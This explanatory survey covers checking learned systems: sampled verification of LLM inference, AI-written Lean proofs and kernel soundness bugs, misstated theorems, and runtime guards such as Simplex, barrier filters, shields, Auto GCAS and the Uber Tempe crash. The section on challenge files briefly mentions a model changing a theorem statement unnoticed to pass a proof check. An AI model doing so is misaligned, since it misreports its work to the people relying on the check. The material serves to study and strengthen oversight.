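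For large language models, complete cryptographic proofs still take too long. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token (word fragment) for models the size of Llama 2. Most practical methods therefore check a sample. *DiFR* (2025) reruns some of a provider's answers on a trusted copy of the model and compares the results. Each rerun takes as much work as the original, so the saving comes entirely from sampling. If a provider tampers with 1% of its answers, rerunning 300 at random gives about a 95% chance of including at least one tampered answer, though the other tampered answers have already reached users.

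*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) samples parts of a single run instead, on models with up to 70 billion parameters. The server first commits to its intermediate results, so that it can't change them later, and then has to prove that it did randomly chosen parts of the computation correctly. If it falsifies one part out of 80 and the auditor picks eight, the auditor misses the fault nine times out of ten. A server that takes shortcuts throughout the computation is much easier to catch. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports overheads of less than 1% for its own method, so computing time is no longer the main obstacle to such partial audits.

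All of these methods check whether a network was run as specified, not whether its answer is right. If a road classifier labels a cyclist as a shadow, Slalom will confirm that the classifier's weights produce "shadow" for that photograph. It can catch a failing chip or a dishonest server, but not mistakes the network learned in training.

### Proofs found by AI and checked by a kernel

In mathematics, a checker can test the answer itself, because a theorem's statement defines exactly what a proof must establish. Mathematicians write such proofs in a proof assistant, a program whose language is precise enough for a computer to check every step. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013.

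Lean turns each proof into a single long expression, and a small program called the kernel checks it piece by piece. For example, a proof of "A and B" must contain a proof of A and a proof of B. If the proof uses "A implies B" to obtain B, it must also supply a proof of A. The expression is a certificate, so we don't need to trust whoever or whatever wrote it. Even if an AI model guesses, copies or searches at random, the kernel will reject any proof with an invalid step.

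Until recently, people had to translate proofs into formal proofs by hand. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic's models produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

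The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for some 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, generating some 130 billion tokens. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. In November, Tao (2026) announced further proofs by Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, made with heavy AI assistance, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. These proofs show that the breakdown can happen without any outside force, both for Navier–Stokes and for the related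 Euler equations, which leave out friction.

Checking a proof takes far less computation than finding it. One of Lean's newer kernels checks the entire standard library of Lean mathematics, 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. Very long proofs can still require a lot of memory to check. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes that his computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

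The check is useful even for expert work. When OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, fewer than half came with Lean code. Three papers have since been withdrawn because of a sign error, and none of them came with Lean code.

### Faults in the kernel and the software around it

Kernels can have faults too, and several serious ones were found in 2026. In July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's creator explains the fault in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). In certain definitions, the kernel discarded a part it treated as unused without checking it first, and the disproof hid an invalid expression there. The kernel therefore accepted a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. The Lean team had a fix one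 hour after receiving the report.

Careful users already ran a second, independently written kernel called nanoda. But a week-old version of nanoda accepted the same disproof because of an unrelated bug that its developers had just repaired. Some people suggested restricting the part of Lean that had let Kumar send such a definition to the kernel. De Moura rejected this because an attacker can bypass that part, and the kernel has to catch invalid proofs on its own.

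More faults followed in August, some of which OpenAI's models had found. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), one of them also affected nanoda. Others were in lower-level code that the kernel relies on. An outdated arithmetic library could give wrong results in rare cases, and on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an overflowing counter could corrupt data and let a false proof through. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean marking a nonsensical few-line proof as correct. That fault was outside the kernel, in a function that extracts pieces of text.

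Lean's developers responded by verifying the checker. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and that one command runs a proof through all of them. Under close human supervision, Anthropic's Claude wrote one of the four, con-leche, and a proof that this kernel never accepts a contradiction. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel itself, but not in the compiler that translates it for the machine. A second version, written in another language and compiled with a different compiler, makes it unlikely that the same compiler bug affects both.

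The proof about con-leche assumes that a standard form of set theory is consistent, so users still have to trust the underlying logic. They also have to check a proof's axioms, the statements it takes as true without proof. A Lean file can add new axioms, so anyone could "prove" an open conjecture in one line by declaring it an axiom. This is easy to detect because Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on.

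### Whether the statement says what its author meant

A perfect kernel can still accept a proof of the wrong theorem. Buzzard's example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, though no one could prove it.

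A misstatement that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because a proof then exists. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built one from the Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0. Karazoupis replaced the requirement that two primes add up to the target with the requirement that their sum minus the target equals 0. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfied the statement for 20, because 6 − 20 counts as 0, and for every other even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks accepted the proof. Of the 999,998 targets tested, 3 and 3 actually add up to only one, the number 6.

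Rute (2025) recommends fixing the statement before anyone looks for a proof, using a "challenge file" that contains the theorem with its proof left blank. A tool called Comparator then checks that a submitted proof establishes exactly that theorem. This stops a model from changing the task unnoticed, but Rute warns that the challenge file itself may be wrong. Karazoupis's false Goldbach proof passed Comparator because he had written the misleading statement himself.

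Readers also have to compare the Lean theorem with the one in the paper. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code that Xena counts, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed otherwise. For a paper on Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, the Lean code proves only one of the corollaries.

The argument in a paper can also differ from the one in Lean. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this is the case for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The objection doesn't affect the Lean theorem, which has its own complete proof, but it means that readers can't treat the Lean check as a check of the written argument. The paper also proves that no algorithm can faithfully translate all mathematical prose, though people can still check a particular statement by reading it.

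The amount they have to read varies widely. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them written by AI, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove. This reasoning works for mistakes like the zero in Fermat's equation, but not for mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove, like the subtraction in Karazoupis's version of Goldbach.

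## Overriding a learned controller when its next action may be unsafe

A controller is a program that reads a machine's state and outputs commands, such as a steering angle or a braking force, often many times a second. If a neural network turns a drone three degrees to the left, no certificate can show that the angle was right, and a recovery block can't undo the turn.

In Sha's Simplex architecture, before a command takes effect, a checker predicts the state it would leave the system in. The checker accepts the command if the fallback controller could still keep the system safe from that state. This test is weaker than a test of correctness. Sha gives a command "the benefit of doubt" if it passes, even though it may be slow, wasteful or pointless.

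### Simplex and the recoverable set

Simplex consists of a learned controller, a verified fallback controller and a verified switching rule, which is the checker. In each cycle, typically a fraction of a second, the rule determines which controller acts.

The checker must test whether the system can be kept safe, not just whether it is safe right now. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. The recoverable set excludes such states because it contains only those from which the fallback is guaranteed to keep the system safe.

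Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define this set exactly. Let β(s) be the fallback's action in state s, and f(s, a) the state that follows when the system takes action a in state s. The recoverable set R is the largest set of states that meets two conditions:

- R contains no unsafe state.
- If s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R.

When the learned controller outputs an action a in state s, the checker computes the predicted next state, f(s, a). If that state is in R, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback acts. The next state is in R either way, so a system that starts in R never leaves it, whatever the learned controller does. Engineers have to verify the fallback, the checker and the model f, but they can retrain or replace the learned controller without verifying them again.

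For simple systems, engineers can work out a formula for R in advance. For complicated ones, the checker can instead simulate the fallback from the predicted state until it reaches a situation known to be safe. That might be standing still for a car, or flying in a circle for an aeroplane, which can't stop. Hobbs and colleagues note that the simulation takes less preparation but becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

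### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback is full braking at 5 m/s², so stopping from speed v takes v²/10 metres, or 40 metres at the present speed. The learned controller outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s² for the next cycle of 0.1 seconds. If the checker accepts:

1. The car covers 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 metres during the cycle.
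2. Its speed rises to 20.2 m/s.
3. Stopping from that speed takes 20.2² / 10 = 40.80 metres.

The total is 42.81 metres, so the checker must refuse full acceleration unless at least that much road is clear. Comparing the clear distance with the present braking distance of 40 metres is not enough, because a car with 41 metres clear can still stop now, but after one cycle of acceleration it would have 38.99 metres left and need 40.80.

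Holding the speed at 20 m/s for one cycle requires 42 metres of clear road, so with 42.4 metres the car could safely keep its speed. But Simplex can only choose between the learned controller's action and the fallback's, so it would brake at full force for six cycles before it could accept an acceleration of 2 m/s² again.

### Checking the fallback's plan at run time

For many machines, nobody can prove what the fallback's recoverable set is. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, therefore drop the requirement that the fallback be verified. It can be another neural network, because the checker tests each of its plans while the system runs. A cycle works like this:

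1. The learned controller outputs a command.
2. The fallback outputs a plan that begins with this command and then brings the system to safety.
3. The checker simulates the plan. The plan passes if it avoids every unsafe state and ends in a situation that will stay safe indefinitely.
4. If the plan passes, the checker stores it in place of the old one. If it fails, or the simulation takes too long, the checker keeps the old plan.
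5. The system carries out the next command of the stored plan.

The system has to start with a safe plan, such as staying parked. The checker then replaces a plan only with another safe one, so the system always has a safe plan to follow. A checker that rejected every new plan would be just as safe but useless, because the system would never leave its first plan. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the learned controller keeps full control when each of its commands leaves some safe continuation, the fallback finds one, and the checker accepts it.

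Simulations tested the method on robots that started evenly spaced around a circle and had to reach the opposite side, so their direct paths all crossed in the middle. With seven robots, the fallback produced a plan at step 11 in which two robots' paths crossed. The checker rejected it, and the stored plan steered the robots apart. With 12 robots, the checker fell back on stored plans 10 times. All 12 reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the required 1.7.

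Their other study used a detailed simulation of F-16 fighter aircraft, which also had to cross a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks compressed from a table hundreds of gigabytes in size, which came from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had designed ACAS Xu mainly for encounters between two aircraft, so larger groups were likely to expose mistakes. The checker required a separation of 1,500 feet, three times the distance that counts as a near mid-air collision.

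| Aircraft | Smallest separation, networks alone | Smallest separation, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft on long detours. Black-Box Simplex let them fly much closer to their direct routes. With 15, the aircraft flew in a pattern like a roundabout, though nobody had programmed them to.

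The checks could be too slow for real flight. The simulator ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. At that rate, simulating one minute of flight for 15 aircraft one after another takes about 16 seconds, but the controllers chose a new manoeuvre every two seconds. The aircraft would stay safe because they follow their stored plans when a check is late, but the learned controller would rarely be in control. Simulating the aircraft in parallel would reduce the delay.

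### Handing control back and retraining the network

In the original Simplex, the learned controller stays off after a rejected command until someone turns it back on. If it regained control as soon as its output became acceptable, it might repeat the mistake, and control could switch rapidly between the two controllers. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex sets a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away, and retrains the network in the meantime.

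One test used a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s, which had to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. At top speed, the checker hands control to the fallback if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. This distance allows 0.2 metres for braking, 0.2 as a safety margin and 0.01 for gaps between the sensors. The network gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, so it has several steps before the checker could intervene again.

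While the fallback drives, the network keeps outputting actions that the rover doesn't carry out. The software simulates what each would have done and uses the result for training, with a large penalty for unrecoverable actions. In 10,000 runs, the fallback took over 456 times, which allowed about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the checker from 1,000 starting points:

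| | Before retraining | After about 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unrecoverable action | 100 | 8 |
| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Runs that ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

Continuing the original training for another 3 million steps helped much less than retraining. Retraining was more efficient because it used situations the rover actually met. But the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout training and testing, so the improvement may be smaller in a new environment.

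The other main test was an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its fallback can turn the pump off but can't remove insulin already given, so the checker has to act well before blood sugar gets too low. Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a badly trained network. It reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs at first, and in none after 61 updates.

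How a network is trained on its rejected actions greatly affects whether it learns to avoid them. For the task of balancing a pole, Phan and colleagues tried replacing each unrecoverable action with a safe one and training only on the replacement. This left the network's mistakes out of the training data, so training couldn't teach it to avoid them. Without the checker, the resulting networks output an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while networks that had been penalized for their own unrecoverable actions did so in none.

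### Changing an action as little as possible

If a car's only options are the learned controller's acceleration and full braking, the ride is uncomfortable, and frequent switching also wears out machinery. A filter avoids this by applying the safe action closest to the learned controller's output. For example, if the network outputs 2 m/s² but the highest safe acceleration is 1 m/s², the car accelerates at 1 m/s².

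Many filters use a barrier function, written h. It is a formula whose value is positive inside the recoverable set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the car, with d metres clear and a speed of v,

h = d − v²/10

which is the distance left over after full braking. The filter accepts an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that engineers choose. The margin h may shrink, but the less of it remains, the more slowly it has to shrink. After t seconds it is still at least e^(−αt) times its starting value, so it never drops below zero.

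The distance d falls at the rate v, and the speed changes at the rate a, the acceleration. So dh/dt = −v − va/5, and the condition becomes

a ≤ 5(αh/v − 1)

With α = 1 per second, a speed of 20 m/s and a proposed acceleration of 2 m/s², the filter outputs the following:

| Distance clear | Margin h | Highest safe acceleration | Filter's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 30 m | 2.5 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
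| 60 m | 20 m | 0 | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

The car now slows down gradually, but the filter intervenes much sooner than Simplex. It doesn't allow full acceleration until 68 metres are clear, compared with 42.8 for Simplex. A larger α makes the filter less cautious. With α = 10, this distance falls to 42.80 metres, about a centimetre less than the exact calculation requires. The shortfall arises because the formula uses the rate of change at the start of the cycle, but the car then keeps accelerating for a tenth of a second. Engineers have to add a small margin to cover this.

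When a machine has several controls, such as steering and throttle, the filter solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds only if the machine can always perform some action that satisfies the condition. In the car, full braking always does, because it keeps h constant. If engineers had used h = d, the formula would have ignored braking distance, and the filter might have found no safe action.

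### Computing a shield as a game

Barrier functions suit quantities that change smoothly. Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) developed another method, for systems with a limited number of states and actions, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Engineers state a safety rule in a formal language, and a program computes a shield, in effect a table of the actions allowed in each state. The program treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move for the controller.

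For example, suppose a water tank must always hold between 1 and 6 units. In each step, an open valve lets in 2 units and users draw 0 or 1. So the level rises by 1 or 2 when the valve is open, and stays the same or falls by 1 when it is closed. The valve responds slowly, so each command sets its position for the next step.

The tank has 12 states, one for each combination of six levels and two valve positions. The program first removes every state in which the next step could break the rule no matter what the controller commands. With the valve open, it removes level 6, which is certain to overflow, and level 5, which could rise to 7. With the valve closed, it removes level 1, which could fall to 0. It then looks for states in which every command could lead to one of these three. If it found any, it would remove them and search again, but it finds none, so nine states remain.

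| Level | Allowed commands, valve now open | Allowed commands, valve now closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open or close | None (unrecoverable) |
| 2 | Open or close | Open |
| 3 | Close | Open or close |
| 4 | Close | Open or close |
| 5 | None (unrecoverable) | Close |
| 6 | None (unrecoverable) | Close |

Suppose the level is 3, the valve is open and the learned controller commands it to stay open. The level might rise to 5, which is still within the limits. But the valve would also be open in the next step, when the level could reach 7 and exceed them. The shield therefore changes the command to "close". Alternatively, the shield can give the controller a list of allowed commands to choose from.

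The nine states are the largest recoverable set any controller could achieve for this tank, so engineers don't need to think of a good fallback first. But a machine described by ten quantities with 100 possible values each has 10²⁰ states, far too many for a table. Engineers then have to group similar states and allow an action in a group only if it is safe in every state of that group.

### Protecting aircraft

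Aviation used this approach before it had learned controllers. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 has two sets of control laws, which turn a pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces. Boeing developed the normal laws for the 777, and they optimise its flight over a wide range of conditions. The secondary laws are simpler and come from the Boeing 747, which had used them for more than 25 years. Under the normal laws, the aircraft should always stay within the limits where the secondary laws could keep it stable.

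The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014, can override a human pilot. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery now, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. If the path touches the buffer, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot once it is clear of the ground.

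Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot passed out while turning at almost nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor shouted three times over the radio for him to recover. At the third call, Auto GCAS took over and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

AFRL's account of a save in July 2020 credits the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. A later page from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 and 13. The often-quoted 98% is the share of past ground collisions that engineers designed the system to prevent, not a success rate measured in service.

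Neither organisation gives a matching count of false alarms, although the designers considered them critical. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, six earlier warning systems on the F-16 had not changed the accident rate. They couldn't help an unconscious pilot, and they often warned so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off. The requirements for Auto GCAS therefore put preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot.

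In 1995, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out what they would regard as interference. Based on the results, the designers decided that Auto GCAS should wait until less than 1.5 seconds (about 300 metres at 400 knots) remain before it would be too late to avoid the ground. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so the system should act only when the pilot isn't going to.

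Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015) and found that avoiding false alarms did the most to make the pilots trust the system. Hobbs and colleagues quote one pilot who thought a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

A checker also depends on the information available to it. Auto GCAS can rely on a stored map because the ground doesn't move. By 2017, AFRL had developed and flight-tested a version that also prevents mid-air collisions. This version needs the position and speed of every nearby aircraft, but AFRL reported that no suitable data link was available to share them.

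Learned controllers have also flown a fighter jet, the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that experimental software can fly it. Between December 2022 and September 2023, AI agents controlled it on test flights that ended with mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, a pace that would make repeated verification of the agents impractical. Pilots on board served as the fallback and could switch the AI off. DARPA, the defence research agency behind the project, reported that they never needed to during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but 21 flights are too few to support a claim about rare failures.

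Designers of unmanned aircraft can follow a published standard, F3269-21, from the standards organisation ASTM. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) requires engineers to assure four parts to the level that a safety assessment demands:

- an input manager, which tests incoming data for consistency
- a safety monitor
- a switch
- one or more recovery functions, which are the fallbacks

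The learned component needs no such assurance, and engineers can update it after the aircraft has been certified. A human can serve as a recovery function, as on the X-62A. The ASTM standard also separates the limit that the aircraft must never cross from the earlier threshold at which the monitor intervenes. For the car, the limit is the obstacle, and the threshold for full acceleration is 42.8 metres. The standard counts a situation as covered only if the monitor can detect the danger and a recovery function can deal with it.

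### Model errors and excessive caution

All of these guarantees depend on the model that predicts what the machine will do. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s² instead of 5. Accelerating for one cycle and then stopping now takes 53 metres. A checker that still assumes 5 m/s² would accept the acceleration with only 42.9 metres clear. Even if the fallback then braked perfectly, the car would hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s (32 km/h).

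The checker could always assume 4 m/s², but then it would require 10 metres more than necessary on a dry road. A more cautious model of other people's behaviour has a similar drawback. If the checker assumed that any pedestrian might step into the road at any moment, the car could hardly move through a town.

Uncertainty also grows with the length of the prediction. In one robot test, Mehmood and colleagues allowed disturbances of up to 0.02 units in each component of a robot's position and velocity at every step. After 12 steps, these can add up to 0.64 units in each direction. Two robots could then be almost 1.3 units closer than predicted, when the required separation is only 1.7. Computing all the positions they might reach took about 2 milliseconds, so the main drawback is the extra space the checker must require.

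Barrier functions are hard to find in large state spaces, so researchers increasingly train a neural network, called a neural certificate, to serve as one, often together with the controller. Unlike the certificates of the previous section, a neural certificate doesn't prove anything until someone has verified that it meets the barrier condition throughout the region it is supposed to protect.

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, measured how long it takes to verify a neural certificate for a simulated satellite approaching another. Six numbers describe the satellite's position and speed. A recent verification tool took 50 seconds for a certificate with two layers of eight neurons and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. It hadn't finished after two hours on a certificate with eight layers of 16 neurons, which is still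 a tiny network.

Henzinger and colleagues therefore verify the certificate during operation, and only for the states that the satellite could reach in the next few seconds. This takes far less computation, because a grid with 100 points along each of six dimensions has a trillion points, while a single path through the same space might need about a hundred. Their monitor took less than 16 milliseconds on average in each 100-millisecond cycle.

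Choosing how far ahead to look is difficult. For the certificate that the offline tool couldn't settle, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second look-ahead and in 164 with a 20-second one. Some of the extra warnings are probably false alarms, because a longer look-ahead covers more states, including many that the satellite would never have entered. But a short look-ahead may produce a warning too late for the fallback to work. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge this, and their monitor still relies on a model of the satellite.

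More capable networks still need this kind of protection. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large language and vision models. It lists the accuracy of the simplified models used for checking among the open problems.

The checker also needs to know the machine's current state, which often comes from learned perception. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a fleet of small test cars that sometimes collided because a camera system misjudged their positions. Crenshaw improved the camera system and made it report its confidence in each position, so that the other software could stop a car whose position was in doubt.

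## Checking what a learned system perceives

Crenshaw's test cars collided because their software had the wrong positions for them, and most checks on actions can fail in the same way. If a car's perception system misses a stationary truck 30 metres ahead, the software treats the road as clear, and a rule that checks braking distance accepts full acceleration. The proof of the rule is still valid, but it assumes that the perception system has detected what is on the road.

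Bloomfield and Rushby divide a system's knowledge of the world into two parts. The domain model describes how things behave, such as how quickly a car can brake. The local model describes the current surroundings, including the road layout and the position of every nearby vehicle and pedestrian. Engineers can write the domain model by hand and verify it, but a self-driving car's local model usually comes from neural networks.

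*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that perception software pass on its uncertainty about each object and report an object as "unknown" when it can't classify it. This helps with doubtful detections, but not when a network misses a pedestrian completely, because then there is no detection to flag.

### Assured and unassured guards

Bloomfield and Rushby call a guard assured if engineers can verify it by conventional methods and it does not use machine learning to perceive the world or choose an action. One example is the guard that keeps an unmanned aircraft inside its airspace. An unassured guard may apply a verified rule, but it gets its information about the world from a learned perception system.

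Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye, is an unassured guard when it reads a learned local model. One of its rules sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the rear car and w that of the front car. The rule covers the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at B, while the rear car accelerates at a for its whole reaction time ρ and then brakes only at b. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 m/s², the minimum distance is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 metres.

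Suppose the real gap is 25 metres but the perception system puts the front car 10 metres too far away. The rule is then applied to a gap of 35 metres and raises no alarm. If the system misses the front car, the rule has no gap to check. Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of RSS, of Nvidia's similar Safety Force Field and of REDriver, which checks a car's planned path against Chinese traffic law. All three check actions against the same local model that the driving software uses. Outsiders also can't learn from the published rules how a production car applies them, or what it does when its sensors give conflicting readings.

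### Eight architectures

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight ways to combine learned components with guards. In their comparison, an action guard is a conventional program that checks planned actions against a local model built by learned perception. A backup is an assured guard with its own conventional sensing, such as a simple emergency braking system.

| | Arrangement | Guarantee | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
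| 1 | Learned perception and learned actions, with no guard | None | Safety depends entirely on training and testing |
| 2 | One learned perception system and a backup | Yes | The backup doesn't use the learned local model |
| 3 | One learned perception system and an action guard | None | A correct rule can accept a dangerous action if the local model is wrong |
| 4 | One learned perception system, an action guard and a backup | Yes | The backup provides the guarantee, and the action guard makes emergency interventions rarer |
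| 5 | Two different perception systems with separate local models, one for driving and one for the action guard | None | Nothing compares the two models, and the guard's own model may be wrong |
| 6 | Two different perception systems that build one local model, which the action guard also uses | Weak | One system may correct the other, but nobody can show that they fail independently |
| 7 | Two perception systems with one local model, an action guard and a backup | Yes | The backup provides the guarantee, and better perception reduces the demands on it |
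| 8 | Two perception systems with one local model, an action guard and several specialised backups | Yes | An assured detector picks the backup that suits the current situation |

Every arrangement with a strong guarantee has a backup that works without learned perception. The other parts mainly affect how often the backup has to act. Nuclear power stations use similar layers: a control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and an assured shutdown system acts if both fail. The limitation system helps avoid emergency shutdowns, which are expensive.

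In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a car's driving software classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The backup can't identify boxes, so it would brake hard at the last moment. An action guard with its own cautious perception could change lanes earlier, so the backup would never have to act.

The guarantee covers only the hazards that the backup can detect and handle. A US study sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. They suggest specialised backups for some of these problems. In dense traffic, a car might use forward radar and emergency braking. On a motorway, it might use cameras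 with conventional software to look further ahead, and reduce its speed instead.

Some developers already run conventional and learned perception side by side. *HALO* (2025) describes an autonomous racing car that produces three lists of opponents: one from a conventional program that groups neighboring lidar points, one from a neural network, and one from radar. The first two use the same lidar, so an opponent that the lidar doesn't pick up will be missing from both.

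### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

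| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
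| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. A car travelling at 44 mph, as this one was, can stop in about 28 metres if it brakes at 7 m/s², the limit Uber had set. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and with them the evidence that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

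The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second after detecting an emergency, because the company feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, either the software was supposed to verify the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the software gave her no warning. By the end of the delay, the car could no longer avoid a collision within Uber's braking limit. The software was not designed to brake hard to soften an impact, so it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. The operator had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds, and she turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

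The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking could have served as a backup, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to the NTSB, the companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them. In the other three, the car would have hit her at under 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

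The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor management of safety risks as a contributing cause. They also concluded that switching off Volvo's braking without fully replacing it removed a layer of protection. Uber has since kept Volvo's braking on during automated driving, and its software now keeps an object's earlier positions when its classification changes.

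### A lidar check with a proved range

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) argue in *Perception Simplex* that a backup system for avoiding collisions needs only an object's distance, within a known error, and a line on the road that the car must not cross. It doesn't need to know whether the object is a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian. Classification is the part of perception that most needs a neural network, so a conventional algorithm can do the rest.

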